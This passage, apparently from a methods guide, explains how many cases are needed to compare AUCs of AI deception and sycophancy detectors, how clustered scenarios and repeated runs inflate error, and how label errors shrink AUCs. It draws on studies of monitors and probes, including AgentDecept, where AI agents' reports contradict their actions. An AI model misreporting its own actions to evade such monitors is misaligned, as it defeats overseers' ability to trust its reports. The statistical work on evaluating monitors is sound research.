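For AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85, V₁ is 0.0978, V₂ is 0.0752 and the square root of their product is 0.0858. If r is 0.5, the square brackets contain 0.0978 + 0.0752 − 0.0858 = 0.0872, and N is 7.85 × 0.0872/0.0025, or about 274 positives and 274 negatives. The same calculation gives these numbers for other gaps:

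| AUCs | Gap | Cases per class, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.10 | 117 | 61 | 28 |
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.05 | 543 | 274 | 112 |
| 0.80 and 0.82 | 0.02 | 3,670 | 1,830 | 740 |

The r = 0 column also applies to models tested on separate cases, but each model then needs its own set of that size. All the numbers assume independent, correctly labelled cases, so more cases are needed if prompts are related or labels are wrong.

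A gap of the same size takes fewer cases to detect when the AUCs are higher. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.95 takes about 239, 126 and 59 cases per class, roughly half as many as distinguishing 0.80 from 0.85.

A team with thirty deceptive and thirty honest transcripts has far too few to compare two models whose true AUCs are 0.91 and 0.88. It would need about 190 of each even if r were 0.8, and about 470 if r were 0.5. With thirty of each, its chance of finding a significant difference is about 20% if r is 0.8 and 11% if r is 0.5.

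### Why published tables give other numbers

Hanley and McNeil's table gives 110 cases per class for comparing AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90, and 463 for comparing 0.80 and 0.85. They assumed that each model is tested on separate cases and used a one-sided test, which lowers the numbers. They also calculated the significance threshold as if both models had the lower AUC, which raises the numbers because a lower AUC has a larger variance. With a two-sided test, their method gives 142 cases per class for the 0.10 gap, compared with 117 when the formula uses each model's own variance. DeLong's test estimates each model's variance from the data, so 117 is the better match for it and 142 is a cautious alternative.

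Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, used almost the same settings as the table above, with a starting AUC of 0.80 and gaps from 0.02 to 0.10. For continuous scores with a correlation of 0.8, they needed 36 cases per class for a gap of 0.10 and 909 for a gap of 0.02, compared with 28 and 740 in the table. Most of the difference arises because their correlation is between the two tests' scores, and a score correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an r of only about 0.76. Using 0.76 in the cautious version of the formula reproduces both of their figures.

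Emir and colleagues also report that continuous scores need 24% to 53% fewer cases than ratings on a short scale. That finding is doubtful because they used a different formula for each kind of data. The formula for ratings has no term for the number of rating levels. It also omits a negative term from the variance of each AUC but keeps the matching term in their covariance, which implies that even two identical tests would differ by chance. Restoring the term lowers the largest requirement for ratings from 3,709 cases per class to about 2,610, below the roughly 2,800 for continuous scores. Coarse grades do lose some information, but these numbers do not measure how much.

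### Where the formula is least reliable

The smallest numbers in the table are the least reliable. Hanley and McNeil warn that AUC estimates become noticeably skewed when the expected number of misranked pairs falls below five. They base this expected number on how many independent pairs would give the same standard error. With 28 cases per class and an AUC of 0.90, it is 4.8, so the normal approximation behind the formula is already doubtful. With 61 cases per class, it is about 11.

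When the planned sample is small, its size also depends heavily on r. If r turned out to be 0.7 instead of 0.8, detecting a gap of 0.10 would take 39 cases per class instead of 28. The power with 28 cases per class would be only 47% if r were 0.5. The assumption of exponential scores matters less here, because the classes are equal in size. If the formula gives fewer than about 50 cases per class, an evaluator would do well to simulate the planned test or collect more cases than the formula requires.

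### The smallest gap a fixed test set can detect

Often the test set already exists, and the useful question is what it could detect. If both AUCs have about the same standard error, the standard error of the gap is SE × √(2(1 − r)), where SE now refers to a single AUC. The smallest gap that the test would detect with 80% power is therefore

Smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × SE × √(2(1 − r))

At an AUC of 0.80, this gives:

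| Cases in each class | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The shortcut gives the same smallest detectable difference for improvements and declines, but improvements are easier to detect because a higher AUC has less sampling error. With 50 cases per class, r = 0.5 and a starting AUC of 0.80, the full formula gives a smallest detectable improvement of 0.11 and a smallest detectable decline of 0.14.

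The same calculation can be applied to evaluations described earlier, using Hanley-McNeil standard errors:

| Evaluation | Positives and negatives | AUC used | Smallest detectable gap, r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 12 models | 413 and 333 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Cai and colleagues, six closely ranked models | 284 and 316 | 0.925 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Bajwa and Poesio, four best probes on AI Liar | 27 and 27 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

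Li and colleagues' test set can separate their best model from their worst, whose AUCs differ by 0.13. Neighbouring models in their ranking differ by only about 0.01 on average, which is too little for the set to detect. Bajwa and Poesio's four best probes had AUCs of 0.959, 0.974, 0.989 and 0.992. That range of 0.033 is smaller than their test set could reliably detect, even with r at 0.8. The approximation is also rough here because so few pairs are misranked.

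A reader can also estimate the standard error of a published comparison by dividing the AUC gap by z. *Frailty Assessment in Polymyalgia Rheumatica* compared two questionnaires on the same 52 patients, nine of them frail. The AUCs were 0.960 and 0.899, with a z of 0.94, so the standard error of the gap was about 0.065 and the smallest detectable gap about 0.18. Even a perfect questionnaire would beat an AUC of 0.899 by only 0.101, and the study would probably have missed that difference. Its non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that neither instrument is superior.

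### Estimating r from a pilot

Since r can change the required number fivefold, it is worth running both models on a small pilot set first. With the placement values from the pilot, an evaluator can calculate r directly, as for models A and B. It is even simpler to skip r and use the differences between the two models' placement values:

N = 7.85 × (Dpos + Dneg) / δ²

Dpos is the variance of the differences among the positives, and Dneg is the variance among the negatives. For models A and B, these are 0.032 and 0.012. Detecting a gap of 0.08 would take 7.85 × 0.044/0.0064, or about 54 cases per class, and a gap of 0.05 would take 138.

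Cleveland Clinic's *ROCPOWER.SAS*, the guide to a power-calculation program, reprints part of the table from *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* that converts a correlation between scores into r:

| Average correlation between scores | r at average AUC 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
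| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The evaluator should calculate the correlation between the two models' scores separately for positives and negatives, then average the two results. A single correlation across all cases would be too high, because any two models that can tell the classes apart will both give positives higher scores.

Several programs do the whole calculation. The R package pROC takes two ROC curves from a pilot, estimates their variances and covariance by DeLong's method, and returns the number of cases needed for a chosen power (described in pROC's *Sample size and power computation for ROC curves*). Grolleau and colleagues' tool estimates power by simulation. It draws cases from the pilot with replacement until it has a set of the planned size, runs DeLong's paired test on that set, and repeats this many times. The estimated power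 is the share of tests that give a significant result. The user can also change the proportion of positives, which helps when the pilot has a higher proportion than the final test set will.

This simulation treats the gap in the pilot as the true gap, which is risky when the pilot is small. Models A and B differed by 0.08 in the pilot, but if the true gap were 0.04, the required number of cases would rise from 54 per class to 216. Teams that go ahead only after a promising pilot will tend to overestimate the gap. It is safer to take the variances and r from the pilot and choose δ as the smallest gap that would change a decision.

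The pilot's estimate of r is also uncertain. If it behaves like an ordinary correlation, an r of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95 when estimated from ten cases, and from 0.67 to 0.88 when estimated from 50. For a gap of 0.10, an r of 0.67 requires about 43 cases per class and an r of 0.88 requires about 19, so it is safer to plan with a value near the lower end of the interval.

Users without a pilot have to describe the score distributions in Grolleau and colleagues' tool, where the score correlation defaults to 0.9. At an AUC of 0.80, that implies an r of about 0.87, and the formula above then gives only 75 cases per class for a gap of 0.05. An evaluator who leaves the default unchanged may therefore end up with far too few cases.

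### When there are no more positives

There may be far fewer confirmed examples of deception or sabotage than the formula requires. Adding negatives helps a little. With 25 positives, an AUC of 0.80 and r = 0.8, the smallest detectable gap is 0.11 with 25 negatives and between 0.08 and 0.09 with an unlimited number, depending on how the scores are modelled.

Reducing the number of positives this way often requires many more negatives. MedCalc's *Sample size* page for comparing two ROC curves, part of a statistics program's manual, gives an example with AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, a score correlation of 0.4 and two negatives for every positive. The test requires 133 positives and 266 negatives. With equal classes, the same method would require about 151 of each, so the unequal design uses 18 fewer positives but 115 more negatives. It is a good choice if negatives are very easy to obtain.

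Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 has the same effect as using 2.5 times as many cases. Because r depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are, the evaluator cannot choose it freely, but can avoid lowering it by accident. Both models should score the same cases with the same instructions, and if a judge model grades the cases, the evaluator can average several grades per case to reduce random variation. In an example from Cleveland Clinic, two scanning methods have AUCs of 0.70 and 0.90, and each is used on 50 patients with a narrowed artery and 50 without. The power is 78% if the methods are used on different patients (200 in total), and 94% if they are used on the same 100 patients and r is 0.41.

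A one-sided test needs 21% fewer cases than a two-sided one. It is legitimate if the evaluator commits to it in advance and would treat a result in the other direction the same as no difference, for example when deciding whether to replace an existing monitor with a new one.

If none of this is enough, the team can still publish an interval for the difference in AUC. With 25 cases per class, an AUC of 0.80 and r = 0.8, the interval extends about 0.08 on either side of the estimate. That is too wide to detect a difference of 0.03, but it might rule out a loss of 0.15.

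### Testing a model against chance

Showing that a model ranks cases better than chance usually takes far fewer cases than showing that it beats another model. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) relied on many tests against chance in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compared a language model before and after a change such as "unlearning", which tries to remove specific knowledge. One AI model proposed a description of how the two versions' replies differ. Another used the description to score how likely each new reply was to come from the original version. An AUC above 0.5 means the description identifies a real difference.

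If the scores carry no information, the variance of the AUC is (m + n + 1)/(12mn). With equal classes and N replies in total, this is close to 1/(3N), so for a true AUC of 0.5 + Δ the requirement is

N = (z for significance + z for power)² / (3Δ²)

N here counts both classes together. With 80% power and a one-sided test, Pope and colleagues obtained:

| AUC above 0.5 by | Total replies, 5% level | Total replies, 0.037% level |
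|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 144 | 412 |
| 0.13 | 122 | 351 |
| 0.14 | 106 | 303 |
| 0.15 | 92 | 264 |
| 0.16 | 81 | 232 |

The stricter level is 5% divided by 135, the number of descriptions they tested on one set of prompts.

Testing a scorer against chance is easier in practice than comparing two scorers, because a useful scorer is usually far above chance. A scorer with an AUC of 0.80 is 0.30 above chance, and a two-sided test needs only about 15 cases per class to detect that gap. Distinguishing the same scorer from one with an AUC of 0.85 takes between 112 and 543 cases per class. For a gap of the same size, testing against chance is no easier, because the variance is greatest near an AUC of 0.5. The test then needs about as many cases as a paired comparison near 0.5 with r = 0.5.

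Weak effects are hard to detect even with 400 scored replies per description. For the unlearned model, none of the 135 descriptions passed on a set of prompts about personality and values, with that many replies for each. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that the unlearning had no large side effects in that area. The result supports that reading but doesn't rule out a few small side effects, because a description with a true AUC of 0.55 would have had only about a 5% chance of passing at the strict level.

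Some planning tools give smaller sample sizes. MedCalc's *Sample size* page for a single AUC gives 32 cases per class to show that an AUC of 0.63 is above 0.5. That is just enough for the confidence interval to exclude 0.5 if the observed AUC is exactly 0.63. If the true AUC is 0.63, the observed value will fall below it about half the time, so the power is only around 50%. Pope and colleagues' table gives 61 per class for the same AUC, even with a one-sided test.

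### Comparing rare harm rates

Comparing how often two models produce harmful replies can require thousands of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight public test suites to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely used red-teaming sets.

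Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. Both figures follow from the standard formula for two proportions:

N per model = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the two variances add up to 0.0149 and the squared difference is only 0.000025. The test depends on the number of harmful replies, and if each model were given 3,679 prompts, one would give only about 37 harmful replies and the other about 18.

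Kaur's percentages reflect each suite's size and assumed harm rates, not measurements of any particular model. The suites also test different things. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts check for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges both points. Power is higher for more frequent harms, and half of the suites had adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although evaluators normally give both models the same prompts. A paired test, which compares the models prompt by prompt, could need substantially fewer prompts, but only if the same prompts tend to draw harmful replies from both models. In the best case, every prompt that draws a harmful reply from the safer model also draws one from the other, and a one-sided paired test would need roughly 1,200 prompts.

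Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in 299 prompts would be less than 5%. By the same calculation, seeing no harmful replies on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%. Kaur points out that the same suite can be large enough to set such a limit and far too small for a comparison.

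### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

Measuring a detection rate at 1% false alarms requires at least 100 negatives. With fewer, a single false alarm exceeds 1%, so the test set can't be used to set a threshold at that rate. Bajwa and Poesio therefore leave the detection rate blank for AI Liar, which has 27 honest cases, but still report its AUCs. A 0.1% false-alarm rate would require at least 1,000 negatives.

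Meeting the minimum does not make the threshold accurate. With 100 negatives, a threshold at the highest-scoring one produces one false alarm in the test set. Over repeated samples, 95% of thresholds set this way would have a true false-alarm rate between 0.03% and 3.6%. With 1,000 negatives and a threshold at the tenth highest, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.7%.

A high AUC says little about detection in this region. False-alarm rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of the ROC curve, so a detector that catches nothing there can still have an AUC of 0.99. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a less extreme case. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, added pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken file, and used a judge model to check the agents' reports against what they had actually done. They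 then trained probes on the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, as it read the transcripts. The results on real transcripts from Google's Gemini were:

| Target | Positives and negatives | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claims | 37 and 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any kind of deception | 39 and 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

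The probe for false claims ranks nearly 98% of pairs correctly, but at the strictest threshold it catches seven of the 37 positive transcripts. Its detection rate triples when the permitted false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, so a small error in setting the threshold would change the result substantially. Even with a fixed threshold, the small number of positives leaves the detection rate uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 9% to 34%.

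Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rates per neutral turn of the conversation but counted detections per transcript. A transcript with many turns has many chances to trigger a false alarm, so the rate per transcript could be higher than 1%. But if the AUC of 0.979 comes from the same transcript scores, a threshold that catches only 18.9% of positives can flag at most about 2.6% of negatives. Any more would bring the AUC below 0.979.

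Two detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a strict threshold. On a set of 500 sycophantic and 500 candid replies about arithmetic, two of Bajwa and Poesio's probes had AUCs of 0.879 and 0.861. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first detected 20% of the sycophantic replies and the second 5%. Each threshold depends on only about five false alarms, so some of that difference may be chance.

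A study comparing detection rates therefore needs its own sample-size calculation. If the thresholds were known exactly, distinguishing a 20% detection rate from a 30% one would take about 290 positives per detector if the two detectors were tested on separate cases. If they were tested on the same cases and their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 150. Uncertainty in the thresholds raises both numbers. Obuchowski's *DESIGNROC* provides a program for planning comparisons of either detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate or the full AUC, with paired or unpaired designs.

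## Related cases and repeated runs

The standard errors and sample sizes in the previous sections assume independent cases. Safety test sets often break this assumption, because writing a new scenario takes more work than varying an old one. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test for deception in software engineering, has 720 cases based on 120 scenarios. Each scenario appears in three versions (neutral, with a promised reward, and under pressure) and in two languages.

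A scorer that scores one version of a scenario wrongly is likely to do the same with the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new scenario would. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise research on misaligned AI behaviour for relying on small datasets that repeat similar wording and situations. Many studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly, use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

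### The design effect

A cluster is a group of related cases, such as all the versions of one scenario. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results in a cluster are. It is 0 if two cases from the same scenario are no more alike than two from different scenarios, and 1 if all the cases in a scenario give the same result. When a test set consists of clusters of k cases each, the variance of an average result exceeds the variance for independent cases by a factor called the design effect:

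Design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Suppose an evaluator builds 200 cases from 20 scenarios, ten from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 cases carry about as much information as 200/5.5 = 36 independent ones. The standard error is √5.5, or 2.3, times the figure for independent cases. Other values of ρ give:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent cases | Standard error multiplied by |
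|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 22 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 |

Writing more versions of the same scenarios soon adds little information. With ρ at 0.5, 100 versions of each scenario would make 2,000 cases, equivalent to only about 40 independent ones. Adding 20 new scenarios of ten cases each would raise the number of equivalent independent cases from 36 to 73.

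Miller measured the effect of clusters on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error divided by naive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about passages of text | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM, mathematics problems in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H, questions about passages of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

These ratios apply to accuracy and similar average scores, not to AUCs. Solving the design effect formula for ρ gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, yet their correlations are very different, so an evaluator cannot safely borrow a value from another test set.

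### Why the formula is only approximate for an AUC

An AUC compares two classes, so the effect of a cluster of related cases depends on their labels. If all versions of a scenario are deceptive, their errors tend to be in the same direction and add up. If a scenario has both deceptive and honest versions, anything that raises all their scores improves the ranking of the deceptive ones and worsens the ranking of the honest ones, so part of the error cancels.

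Model A's ten replies can illustrate both effects. DeLong's method treats the replies as independent and gives a standard error of 0.113. Nancy Obuchowski extended the method to clustered data in 1997. Her version subtracts the AUC from each reply's placement value and divides the difference by the number of replies in that reply's class. It then adds up the results within each scenario, squares these totals and sums the squares. Multiplying that sum by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of scenarios, gives the variance of the AUC.

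Suppose the highest-scoring deceptive reply and the highest-scoring honest reply come from one scenario, the second-highest of each from another, and so on. The five scenario totals are then −0.032, 0.008, 0.048, 0.008 and −0.032. Their squares add up to 0.00448. Multiplying this sum by 5/4 gives a variance of 0.0056, so the standard error is 0.075.

Suppose instead that the two lowest-scoring deceptive replies share one scenario, the two highest-scoring honest replies share another, and the other six replies are unrelated. The standard error rises to 0.136, with J counted separately for each class.

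AI Liar's pairing of honest and deceptive versions of a scenario resembles the first arrangement. If the two versions tend to get similar scores, Bajwa and Poesio's interval for their weakest probe may be wider than necessary, because it matches a calculation for independent cases.

Related cases are a bigger problem when they add only to the scarce class. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 medical imaging studies, warns against analysing several image segments for each patient with a disease but only one for each patient without it. Someone evaluating an AI model would make the same mistake by writing ten variants of each confirmed deceptive reply to balance a large pool of honest ones. This would increase the number of positives tenfold but add little information about deception.

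For a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation within a cluster of the differences between the two models' placement values. It may be lower than the correlation for either model alone, because a scenario that is hard for both models affects both AUCs. Multiplying the sample sizes in the previous section by the resulting design effect gives the number of cases needed. For AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 with r = 0.5, that number rises from 274 per class to about 1,500 per class when the cases come in single-label clusters of ten with ρ = 0.5.

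### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap avoids having to estimate ρ. The ordinary bootstrap redraws individual cases, while the cluster bootstrap redraws whole scenarios. To compare two models, an evaluator would:

1. Draw scenarios at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set.
2. Keep every case from each drawn scenario, with both models' scores. A scenario drawn twice contributes all its cases twice.
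3. Calculate both models' AUCs on the new set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat the process at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If each scenario has only one label, the evaluator can resample deceptive and honest scenarios separately. *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours* applied the method to single AUCs by resampling patients, because one patient can have several tumours. It also refitted its statistical model in each of 1,000 resamples, so the interval includes the uncertainty from fitting.

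Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested the cluster bootstrap for a single AUC. They based their simulations on a blood test for a pig virus, with 100 animals and six samples from each. In one design, 40 animals gave only negative samples and 60 gave only positive ones. In the other, the 60 each gave one negative sample before infection and five positive ones after.

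Pang and colleagues generated 2,000 data sets for each setting. They compared the ordinary and cluster bootstraps with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws animals and then redraws samples within each chosen animal. At a true AUC of 0.911, the coverage of the 95% intervals was:

| Labels within an animal | ρ between its samples | Ordinary | Cluster | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.02 | 93.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
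| All the same | 0.45 | 75.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| All the same | 0.98 | 55.2% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Mixed in 60 animals | 0.02 | 93.6% | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| Mixed in 60 animals | 0.45 | 82.1% | 93.8% | 96.3% |
| Mixed in 60 animals | 0.98 | 62.8% | 93.8% | 94.9% |

With strongly correlated samples, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval missed the true AUC in more than a third of data sets. It missed somewhat less often when individual animals had both positive and negative samples, partly because some of the shared error cancelled. The cluster bootstrap's interval contained the true AUC in close to 95% of data sets throughout.

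The results also check the design effect formula. When all of an animal's samples had the same label and ρ was 0.45, the cluster intervals were on average 1.66 times as wide as the ordinary ones, compared with the 1.80 that the formula predicts. When ρ was 0.98, the ratio was 2.44, compared with a predicted 2.43.

When samples were nearly independent, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide, by about a third compared with the cluster bootstrap's. Redrawing animals already captures the variation between samples, so redrawing samples within each animal counts much of that variation twice. The cluster bootstrap is therefore the better default. Pang and colleagues left comparisons of two AUCs to future work and note that pROC's bootstrap redraws individual observations for those comparisons too.

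### When there are only a few scenarios

Pang and colleagues' simulated data sets had 100 clusters, far more than many safety test sets have. With only a few scenarios, the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. Its variance estimate is about (J − 1)/J times what it should be, where J is the number of scenarios, and is also unstable when J is small. If the scenarios contributed equally and their contributions were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 85% of the time with five scenarios, 90% with ten and 93% with 20.

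With J scenarios, a partial remedy is to multiply the bootstrap standard error by √(J/(J − 1)) and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. This widens the interval by 58% with five scenarios, 22% with ten and 10% with 20.

Clusters of unequal size reduce the effective number of cases further. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system for finding security flaws on 72 vulnerabilities from 12 AI-agent projects, 22 of them from a single project. In the first run, the system succeeded on 19 of those 22 and on 24 of the other 50. If every task in a project gave the same result, the 12 projects would provide only about as much information as six of equal size. A large cluster can dominate an AUC in the same way as it can dominate these success rates. Liang and colleagues sensibly also report their results without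 the largest project.

### Variation between runs

Even on a fixed set of cases, an AI model's scores can change from one run to the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes such variation to random sampling of the model's output, hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. The two variances add up:

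Total variance = variance from the choice of cases + variance between runs

An example from Wang shows why a small spread between runs does not make a result precise. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each repeats its own answers exactly on every run. The variation between runs is zero, but a different set of 100 questions would typically change either model's score by about five, so the lead of two is well within sampling error.

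Averaging several runs reduces only the variance between runs. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance from the choice of questions is then 1/12, and the variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

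Averaging over repeated runs helps more when the variance between runs is the larger of the two variances. Wang compared many pairs of models on accuracy benchmarks and found that it usually was, so averaging could greatly increase power. Those results do not cover AUCs or account for clusters of related cases.

Liang and colleagues' results show the opposite case. Their system's average success rate was 59.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points over three runs. If the 72 tasks were independent, a single run would have a standard error of about 5.8 points. Averaging the three runs lowers the standard error only to about 5.5 points, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks.

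Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output, can make runs agree without making the result more precise. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a temperature of zero removes the variance between answers to the same question but raises the variance from the choice of questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single answer at normal temperature. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from differences between answers at 0.8, but the totals were similar.

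### Averaging AUCs and averaging scores

An evaluator with several runs per case can calculate an AUC for each run and average the AUCs, or average each case's scores and calculate one AUC. The first method estimates how well a single run ranks cases. The second estimates how well the average of several runs ranks them, and it usually gives a higher AUC because averaging partly cancels the random errors in each case's scores.

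Suppose that scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, half of it from differences between cases and half from differences between runs, and that a single run has an AUC of 0.80. Averaging the AUCs of five runs still gives about 0.80, while averaging each case's scores over the five runs before computing the AUC gives about 0.86. With 50 cases per class, a single run's AUC has a standard error of 0.043. The average of five AUCs has a standard error of 0.033, and more runs cannot reduce it below about 0.029.

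Medical researchers make the same distinction between one reader and a panel. *Statistical evaluation of reader variability* averaged five readers' ratings of 100 images and reported the AUC of the mean rating, 0.922, separately from the individual readers' AUCs. Which AUC to use for an AI monitor depends on how the company will run it. If the monitor will score each reply once, the relevant figure is the average of the single-run AUCs. Comparing one model's single-run AUC with another's AUC from averaged scores would favour the second model.

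Repeated scores for one reply are not additional cases, so a bootstrap has to resample them together. Several replies to one prompt are separate cases, but they belong to the same cluster. An evaluator who wants a conclusion that also holds for other judge models can use methods from multi-reader studies. *A Large Web-Based Observer Reliability Study of Early Ischaemic Signs*, for example, used a method for AUCs that generalises to both new readers and new brain scans.

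### A table with errors of 0.001

Cai and colleagues report a ± value after the AUC of each of the 15 AI models they used to run DECOR, their deception detector. These values range from 0.001 to 0.007 for detecting deceptive replies, and two of the values for the stated reasoning behind the replies are 0.000. They label the values standard deviations but do not state what varied or how many runs they made.

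The ± values almost certainly describe variation between runs on the same cases. Cai and colleagues interpret a small value as a sign of "robustness and stability", and they set the temperature to zero for all models except those built for extended reasoning. If the values measured sampling error, they would be similar for similar AUCs on the same replies, but Qwen3-235B has 0.927 ± 0.001 and DeepSeek-R1 has 0.916 ± 0.007. On the smaller set of 47 dialogues, DECOR's ± value is 0.064 for replies and 0.008 for reasoning, although the number of dialogues is the same.

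The Hanley-McNeil formula gives much larger errors for these results:

| Detector and material | AUC and printed ± | Deceptive and honest cases | Standard error from the class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECOR with GPT-4o, replies | 0.935 ± 0.001 | 284 and 316 | 0.011 |
| DECOR with DeepSeek-R1, replies | 0.916 ± 0.007 | 284 and 316 | 0.012 |
| DECOR with Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 0.967 ± 0.000 | 237 and 363 | 0.008 |
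| DECOR, reasoning in the smaller set | 0.772 ± 0.008 | 47 in all | about 0.07, if split evenly |

For GPT-4o, the sampling error is about 11 times the printed value, and probably larger still because the 600 replies are not independent. The prompts come from *DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which has 30 scenarios in each of five domains and six single-turn prompts per scenario. Cai and colleagues used 120 prompts per domain, an average of at least four per scenario. If each scenario had four prompts whose replies all had the same label, and ρ were 0.5, the standard error would rise from 0.011 to 0.017. It would rise less if some scenarios had both deceptive and honest replies.

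The printed values are also imprecise measures of run-to-run variation. Wang warns that a standard deviation calculated from a few overall scores can be quite inaccurate. If Cai and colleagues made three runs, a value of 0.001 would be compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.0005 to 0.006. They report GPT-4o's AUC for reasoning as 0.920 ± 0.003 in one table and 0.920 ± 0.001 in another.

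A reader who mistakes the printed ± values for sampling errors will see differences that the data do not establish. On replies, DECOR with GPT-4o scored 0.935 ± 0.001, and the closest rival, CoT Red-Handed (an adapted monitoring method), scored 0.931 ± 0.001. If the ± values are treated as standard errors, this gap has a z of 2.8. With the actual sampling errors, it would be significant only if the correlation r between the two AUC estimates were above about 0.98, even before allowing for clusters.

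DECOR's advantage on reasoning is better supported. It scored 0.920 and the best alternative scored 0.875, which gives a z of about 2.2 if we treat the two estimates as independent. Accounting for clusters would probably lower z, while accounting for pairing would raise it. Cai and colleagues could calculate the net effect from their existing scores with a cluster bootstrap over the scenarios.

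## Wrong and uncertain labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Labels in AI safety tests come from human annotators, AI judges or keyword rules, and all three make mistakes. The two specialists who labelled replies and reasoning for DECOR disagreed on 86 of 1,200 items, about 7%, before they discussed them. How much labelling errors distort an AUC comparison depends on whether the errors are related to the models' scores.

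### Errors unrelated to the scores

Suppose that a fraction a of the labelled positives are really negative and a fraction b of the labelled negatives are really positive. Suppose also that, within each true class, mislabelled cases get the same range of scores as correctly labelled ones. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls this a mutual contamination model. If A is the true AUC, a randomly chosen labelled positive and labelled negative form one of four kinds of pair:

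| True class of labelled positive and labelled negative | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Positive and positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Negative and negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Negative and positive | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the results and subtracting 0.5 gives

Observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5)

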